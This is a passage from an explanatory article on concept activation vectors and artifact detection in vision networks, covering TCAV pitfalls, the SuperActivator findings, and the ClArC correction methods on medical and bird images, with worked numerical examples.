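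The small similarity in the second dataset was enough to make TCAV's scores misleading. "Red" got a high score for the class "striped triangles", although colour wasn't part of the class definition. The network had correctly classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles, so it probably wasn't using red. The CAVs for different colours pointed partly away from each other, so the detector for red included "not blue" and "not green". A clean picture with unusually little blue or green could therefore score higher for red even if it contained no red.

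Retraining can help explain why a clean image scores high. If only one of ten retrained detectors flags a photograph, the cause is probably an accident of that detector's training set. If all ten flag it, the photograph probably contains either the concept or something that the training images consistently confuse with it. Pasting and covering parts of the picture can then show which.

### The highest scores in vision transformers

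*The SuperActivator Mechanism* (Goldberg, Stein and colleagues, 2025), a study of transformers, found that a detector's highest scores were the most useful ones, although the results above might suggest that they deserve little trust. The researchers scored each token, or image patch, separately for a concept, so they could compare tokens on a labelled object with tokens from images that did not contain it.

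Goldberg and colleagues tested concept detection in Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, a model that takes both images and text. In a dataset of surface materials, only about 40 per cent of the tokens on the object scored above the 98th percentile of the tokens from other images, even at the best layer. But most images with the concept had at least one token above that level, so the researchers detected a concept by the highest token score in the image. They chose the threshold for each concept on separate validation images.

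They measured the results with F1, which combines precision, the share of flagged images that contain the concept, with recall, the share of images with the concept that the detector flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table shows the results for two collections of everyday photographs.

| Method | COCO | Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Highest token score | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Asking the model in words whether the concept is present | 0.69 | 0.68 |
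| Average token score | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Score of the [CLS] token | 0.57 | 0.64 |

As with maximum pooling and small artifacts, the highest score has the advantage that the rest of the picture doesn't dilute it.

The threshold has to be very high because an image contains many tokens, and any one of them can cause a false alarm. Suppose each image has 500 tokens and the threshold is the 98th percentile of scores for tokens from images without the concept. An average of ten tokens per clean image would exceed it, so almost every clean image would raise an alarm. If the tokens were independent, keeping false alarms to 5 per cent of clean images would require a threshold that only about one clean token in 10,000 exceeds. Goldberg and colleagues found that detection was usually best when only the top 5 to 10 per cent of the tokens on the object exceeded the threshold. Lowering the threshold to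 include more of the object's tokens also admitted too many tokens from images without the concept.

One photograph shows a dog reflected in a car mirror. The detector for animals gave several scores above its threshold. The detector for people also gave the dog fairly high scores, which someone looking at the map could easily have mistaken for evidence of a person, but none of them reached that detector's threshold.

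### Why attention could produce such a tail

Goldberg and colleagues explain the high scores by attention, the step in which each token collects information from the others. They assume that some part of the attention step reads a concept's direction and writes the result back along the same direction. Ignoring everything else in the layer, token i's score sᵢ then changes to

sᵢ + λ Σⱼ αᵢⱼsⱼ

where λ is the strength of the effect. The weights αᵢⱼ add up to 1 for each i and are proportional to exp(γsᵢsⱼ), with γ positive. A token with a high score therefore gives more weight to other tokens with high scores.

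Suppose one token scores 2, another scores 1 and eighteen score 0. With λ = 0.5 and γ = 1, one step changes these scores to about 2.73, 1.31 and 0.08. The gap between the top two tokens grows from 1 to 1.42, while the gap between the second token and the rest grows from 1 to only 1.24. Repeating the step spreads the top scores further apart at first. Eventually the high-scoring tokens all give most of their weight to the same extreme token and receive almost the same update, so their relative differences shrink. Goldberg and colleagues argue that real transformers have too few layers for this shrinking to dominate.

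Researchers found parts with the required behaviour for every concept and model they studied. Switching these parts off reduced the gap between the top scores and the rest more than switching off random parts. But the theory requires the scores to be lopsided to begin with, and doesn't explain what makes them so.

This explanation does not apply to convolutional networks. Attention computes its weights from the contents of each image's tokens and can connect any two tokens, whereas a convolution applies the same weights to every image and connects only neighbouring positions. A convolutional network might still concentrate its evidence in a few high scores for some other reason, but Goldberg and colleagues tested only transformers.

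A test on convolutional networks would have to keep the order used by Goldberg and colleagues, who compute a score for each token and then take the maximum. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues take the maximum of each channel before combining the channels. In the stop sign example, a picture might have a yellow activation of 4 on a taxi and a square-corner activation of 3 on a distant window. Taking the channel maximums first gives 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 3 − 3 = 1.8, the same score as the pasted yellow square. Scoring each position separately gives −0.6 at both places if the other feature is absent there, so the false alarm disappears.

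### How reliable high scores can still be wrong

The transformer results are compatible with the fact that watermarked and other unusual clean images score high in convolutional networks. An F1 of 0.83 is an average over many concepts. If precision and recall were both 0.83, 17 per cent of the flagged images would not contain the concept. These errors may not be random, and a higher threshold may not remove them.

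Suppose someone runs a hurdle detector on 500 photographs with hurdles, 10,000 ordinary photographs without them and 50 photographs of zebras. Each group's scores follow a bell curve, with averages of 3, 0 and 4 respectively. The standard deviation is 1 for the first two groups and 0.5 for the zebras.

| Threshold | Hurdles flagged | Ordinary photographs flagged | Zebras flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
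| 2 | 421 | 228 | 50 |
| 3 | 250 | 13 | 49 |
| 4 | 79 | 0 | 25 |

Raising the threshold from 2 to 4 removes almost all the false alarms on ordinary photographs. At the highest threshold, most flagged images still contain hurdles, so the top scores are reliable on average. But every remaining false alarm is a zebra, and the detector still flags half of the zebras. If the test collection had no zebras, the test would show no false alarms at that threshold. Goldberg and colleagues chose their thresholds on validation images and measured average performance on test images from the same datasets, so their results provide little evidence about rare kinds of photographs.

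A similar effect occurs in classifiers that answer only when their confidence is above a threshold. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found that raising the threshold increased average accuracy but could lower accuracy for the worst-off group, especially when the classifier relied on a spurious correlation. For example, doctors often use a chest tube to treat pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. A classifier can learn to look for the tube and miss the condition in patients without one. It may be highly confident in these wrong answers, so a higher threshold keeps them while discarding correct answers with lower confidence.

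That work measured confidence in class labels, so it is only indirect evidence about concept detectors. It also found that reducing the differences between groups before applying a threshold can reduce the harm afterwards. For the hurdle detector, this suggests adding zebra images to the training examples without hurdles rather than raising the threshold, which would discard most of the real hurdles before it excluded the zebras.

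## What happens when clean images are flagged or corrected

The harm from a false alarm depends on how the flag is used. Suppose 50 images in a collection of 10,000 have an artifact, and an analyst flags every image that scores above the 99th percentile of the clean ones. Suppose also that the detector catches 45 of the 50. It will also flag 1 per cent of the 9,950 clean images, or about 100, so only 45 of the roughly 145 flagged images, or 31 per cent, will have the artifact.

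This is a good result for an analyst who checks the flagged images by hand, since 145 images drawn at random would contain fewer than one artifact on average. Deleting the flagged images and retraining the network also removes 100 clean images, perhaps including most of the zebras. A third option is to keep every image and change its activations while the network is in use, but then a false alarm can change how the network classifies a clean image.

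### Finding affected medical images

The ranking test in Pahde and colleagues' *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* used the ISIC2019 skin photographs, 10,662 images of the digestive tract and 28,878 chest X-rays. The table compares filter CAVs with the best single unit for each artifact, both from the third of ResNet50's four blocks.

| Artifact | AUC, CAV | Average precision, CAV | AUC, unit | Average precision, unit |
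|---|---|---|---|---|
| Band-aid | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Ruler | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Pacemaker | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| Microscope circle | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| Timestamp | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| Brightness | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 |

Average precision is computed by going down the ranking, noting at each image with the artifact what share of the images so far have it, and averaging these shares. For pacemakers, the unit's AUC is almost as high as the CAV's, but its average precision is only 0.20, so an annotator would have to look at many more X-rays without a pacemaker. In the next block, however, a unit did better than the CAV for pacemakers, reaching 0.95 compared with 0.77.

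Some of the apparent mistakes were errors in the labels, as with the unlabelled rulers and pacemakers mentioned earlier. Pahde and colleagues also show a high-scoring skin photograph with barely visible, unlabelled ink. For the inserted microscope circles and timestamps, the high-scoring untouched images already contained similar artifacts. These examples are too few to estimate what share of the false alarms were correct. But if 20 of the 100 clean images flagged in the opening example had an unlabelled artifact, 65 of the 145 flags would be correct, or 45 per cent instead of 31 per cent.

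The researchers suggest using such discoveries to improve the detector.

1. Train a CAV on a small set of images known to have the artifact.
2. Rank the remaining images by their scores.
3. Inspect the highest-scoring ones and correct their labels.
4. Retrain the CAV with the new labels, and repeat until the labels stop changing.

This procedure can't easily correct the detector's blind spots, because nobody inspects the low-scoring images. If the first CAV recognises only blue band-aids, beige ones may stay among the negative examples, which would train the next CAV to give them low scores too. Inspecting a random sample of low-scoring images in each round would help.

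### Moving every image to the clean average

Anders and colleagues proposed projective class artifact compensation (P-ClArC), which removes an artifact's effect at one layer without retraining the network. If v is a CAV of length one and z is the average activation vector of clean images, the method replaces an image's activations a with

a′ = (I − vvᵀ)a + vvᵀz

where I is the identity matrix. The first term removes whatever lies along v, and the second puts the clean average in its place. An equivalent formula is

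a′ = a − (v·a − v·z)v

so each image moves along v by the difference between its score and the clean average. Afterwards, all images have the same score.

Suppose v is (0.6, 0.8) and z is (1, 1), which gives a clean average score of 1.4. A clean image with activations (4, 2.5) scores 4.4, or 3 above the average. P-ClArC subtracts 3v, which is (1.8, 2.4), and leaves (2.2, 0.1). This moves the image's activations by 3 even though it has no artifact. If an artifact then raised the original image's score by another 3, the method would subtract 6v, and half of that would come from the original image.

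Whether the shift causes an error depends on how the later layers use the activations. Suppose a class output is w·a. If w is (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to v, the output is 1.7 before and after the correction. If w is (1, 0), the output falls from 4 to 2.2, and a network that assigns the class when the output is above 3 would no longer assign it to this image. Correction therefore causes an error when features that the network needs overlap with v and the image is close enough to the decision boundary for the change to move it across.

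P-ClArC would leave clean images unchanged if every other concept were perpendicular to the artifact's direction, because clean images' scores along that direction would not vary. Bareeva and colleagues tested this on ResNet18 networks by plotting the scores of 500 random clean images alongside the scores of images with the artifact. For the green box they had planted as a backdoor in bird images, the clean scores varied considerably, and clean images of the attacker's target class scored notably high. For light reflections in skin photographs, clean images scored high if they showed pale skin or white patches, features that could matter for the diagnosis.

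A likely explanation for the green box result is that the box makes the network treat a bird as the target class. Near the output, where Bareeva and colleagues measured the direction, the box's effect on the activations would then include features that real birds of that class also produce. A poorly estimated direction is a less likely explanation, because their pattern CAV, computed from paired images, had an average cosine similarity of 0.82 with the measured changes.

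### Correcting only some images

Bareeva and colleagues proposed reactive correction, which applies P-ClArC only when an image meets a condition. The condition might be that the network predicted a class associated with the artifact, or that a detector found the artifact. The researchers tested these two conditions, separately and together. Other possible conditions are that the artifact contributed to the prediction, that the network appears to be using a strategy already identified as undesirable, or that an expert asks for the correction.

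The table shows the results for the green box. Each cell gives the percentage of bird images classified correctly, first for clean images and then for images with the box.

| Images corrected | ResNet18 | VGG16 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8 / 12.1 | 98.8 / 27.3 | 99.4 / 6.1 |
| All | 40.1 / 100.0 | 59.9 / 0.0 | 91.6 / 3.0 |
| Target class predicted | 40.1 / 100.0 | 98.8 / 27.3 | 99.4 / 6.1 |
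| Box detected | 97.6 / 97.0 | 95.2 / 3.0 | 99.4 / 3.0 |
| Both | 97.6 / 97.0 | 98.8 / 27.3 | 99.4 / 6.1 |

Reactive correction on ResNet18 raised accuracy on birds with the box from 12 to 97 per cent with almost no loss of accuracy on clean birds, but the network may not have recovered its ability to recognise the birds. The percentages fit a test set with 100 clean birds of the target class, 67 clean birds of the other class and 33 birds of the other class with the box. The fully corrected network's reported accuracies, 40.1 per cent on clean birds and 100 per cent on birds with the box, are exactly what it would get by assigning every bird to the other class (67 of 167 and 33 of 33).

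Reactive correction would then amount to assigning every bird with a detected box to the other class, which is always correct in this test. The result is good evidence that the detector found the boxes. Testing the network on target-class birds with a box would show whether it could still tell the two classes apart after the correction.

The clean average, z, may explain why the correction had this effect. Bareeva and colleagues computed the direction from clean images of birds of the other class, with and without the box. If z came from the same clean images, as the method's definition implies, P-ClArC moved every bird image to the other class's average along a direction that separates the classes.

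On VGG16, the figures for the fully corrected network fit the opposite outcome, in which it assigns every bird to the target class. Correcting only the birds that the network already assigned to that class therefore changed no predictions. Accuracy on clean birds stayed the same, and the backdoor remained as effective as before. High clean accuracy after reactive correction can simply mean that the correction had no effect.

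The other set of bird images used ten background objects as Clever Hans artifacts. Suppressing all ten in every image reduced accuracy on clean bird images from 93.3 to 3.6 per cent on ResNet18, from 91.8 to 4.6 per cent on VGG16 and from 86.6 to 10.7 per cent on EfficientNet-B0. Guessing would give about 10 per cent. The drop isn't surprising on EfficientNet-B0, where the cosine similarities between the artifacts' CAVs and the classes' average directions ranged from −0.80 to 0.90.

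Applying both conditions protected most clean images in this case, and clean accuracy was 93.3, 91.8 and 83.4 per cent respectively. However, on birds with the artifacts, which the correction was meant for, EfficientNet-B0's accuracy fell from 97.0 to 1.5 per cent. Those birds belonged to the class associated with the artifacts, so the network had been classifying them correctly, perhaps by relying on the artifacts.

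### Natural artifacts and missed corrections

Bareeva and colleagues also tested the method on ISIC2019, with three naturally occurring artifacts: band-aids, skin markings and reflections. The table lists accuracy on clean photographs first, then accuracy after the researchers added a reflection to every test photograph.

| Images corrected | ResNet18 | VGG16 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
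| None | 83.3 / 50.1 | 79.5 / 20.1 | 85.3 / 57.9 |
| All | 61.0 / 45.1 | 63.8 / 56.8 | 51.5 / 51.7 |
| Associated class predicted | 83.3 / 59.5 | 78.2 / 47.7 | 78.6 / 65.7 |
| Artifact detected | 83.0 / 46.2 | 79.2 / 27.6 | 83.5 / 59.8 |
| Both | 83.0 / 50.3 | 79.2 / 27.4 | 84.4 / 63.0 |

Correcting every photograph lowered clean accuracy by 16 to 34 percentage points, while correcting only those that met both conditions lowered it by less than one point. But the conditions also prevented some useful corrections. On VGG16, correcting every photograph raised accuracy on photographs with an added reflection by 37 points, while using both conditions raised it by only 7. Bareeva and colleagues explain that the conditions aren't always accurate, so some photographs that need correction may not get it.

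The reflection detector for VGG16 was 93.4 per cent accurate on held-out images. It was trained on natural reflections, but the test photographs contained pasted copies, many of which it may have missed. We also can't tell from this accuracy how many clean images the detector would flag in ordinary use. A detector that correctly classified 95 per cent of images with an artifact and 95 per cent of those without it would flag about 48 affected images and about 500 clean ones in the collection of 10,000.

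Reactive correction would still leave about 9,450 clean images in that collection unchanged. The 500 it did change would tend to be those with the highest scores, which P-ClArC moves furthest. Average accuracy over all clean images could hide serious damage to these 500. Reporting accuracy separately for the clean images that the detector flags would measure this damage.

Pahde and colleagues got better results when they applied reactive correction to artifacts they had inserted into medical images. Each cell shows the percentage of images classified correctly, first without the artifact and then with it.

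| Network and artifact | No correction | All images corrected | Reactive correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, microscope circle | 85 / 25 | 42 / 58 | 84 / 59 |
| VGG16, timestamp | 97 / 67 | 78 / 88 | 97 / 89 |
| VGG16, brightness | 83 / 53 | 77 / 78 | 83 / 78 |
| ResNet50, microscope circle | 87 / 28 | 82 / 59 | 87 / 60 |
| ResNet50, timestamp | 97 / 62 | 83 / 92 | 97 / 92 |
| ResNet50, brightness | 81 / 44 | 72 / 76 | 81 / 76 |

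In all six cases, reactive correction kept the full benefit for images with the artifact and restored nearly all the lost accuracy on clean images. These artifacts were probably easier to detect than natural ones, because the researchers had added them in a controlled way. Accuracy on images with the microscope circle remained more than 20 points below accuracy on clean images, so P-ClArC did not fully remove the circle's effect.

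Correction had little effect on the vision transformers that Pahde and colleagues tested. Clean accuracy stayed the same, but accuracy on images with an artifact rose by at most 7 points, even when they corrected every image.

Retraining can avoid the need to decide which images to correct. A related method, RR-ClArC, continues training the network with a penalty equal to the squared sensitivity of its output along the CAV. This pushes the network towards using other features, whereas P-ClArC only removes one. On ResNet50, RR-ClArC raised accuracy with the microscope circle to 76 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for reactive correction, and lowered clean accuracy by only one point. However, it requires training data and more computation.

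### How much depends on artifact labels

All these versions of ClArC need labelled examples to compute the direction, and P-ClArC also needs clean images for the average. The direction's accuracy depends on the quality of the examples. When Bareeva and colleagues computed the green box's pattern CAV from dataset images instead of matched pairs, its cosine similarity with the measured changes in ResNet18 fell from 0.82 to 0.56. For reflections, it fell from 0.62 to 0.47.

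Concept detectors can automate some of the labelling. Pahde and colleagues used CAVs to compute masks of the artifacts, then retrained networks with a penalty for relying on the masked pixels. On VGG16, the computed masks raised accuracy on images with the microscope circle from 25 to 73 per cent, the same as the true masks. On ResNet50, the computed masks gave 43 or 44 per cent, compared with 51 for the true ones. The researchers still needed image labels to train the CAVs.

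*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* compares five correction methods, including P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, when labelled examples are scarce. It omits reactive correction, which was published too late to be included. Four of the five datasets had versions with only 800 training and 200 validation images, in which the artifact or other misleading feature was strongly linked to the class. The researchers tested the methods that need labels both with the true labels and with labels from the clustering method that Anders and colleagues used on ImageNet.

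They found that methods based on explanations of the network's behaviour generally did better than two established alternatives that don't use explanations. This supports the general approach, but it isn't evidence that P-ClArC spares clean images. The clustering was less successful as a source of labels, working poorly when features were complex or when some combinations of class and artifact were very rare.

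Counterfactual knowledge distillation, which uses a teacher's judgments instead of artifact labels, improved the networks most consistently. It alters each image until the network changes its answer, and the teacher then judges whether the altered image shows the new class. If it doesn't, the method adds the altered image to the training data with its original label. The teacher can be a human expert or, to make large experiments practical, a network that doesn't rely on the artifact.

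In one dataset, the misleading feature was a person's gender. In another, it was the colouring of tissue images, which differed between hospitals. Neither gender nor either hospital's colouring is naturally the clean version, so the researchers had to choose one arbitrarily. If they treat one hospital's images as clean, P-ClArC moves all the other hospital's images towards the average of the clean ones.

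Labels also matter for checking whether a correction worked. In one version of the small datasets, the misleading feature matched the class in 98 per cent of images. A network that used only this feature would be 98 per cent accurate on similar data, but wrong about every image in which the feature and the class disagreed. To avoid rewarding such networks, the researchers averaged accuracy over the four combinations of class and feature. The rarest combinations had only two validation images each, so accuracy on each could only be 0, 50 or 100 per cent. The researchers concluded that the validation images were therefore unreliable for choosing settings or comparing corrected networks.
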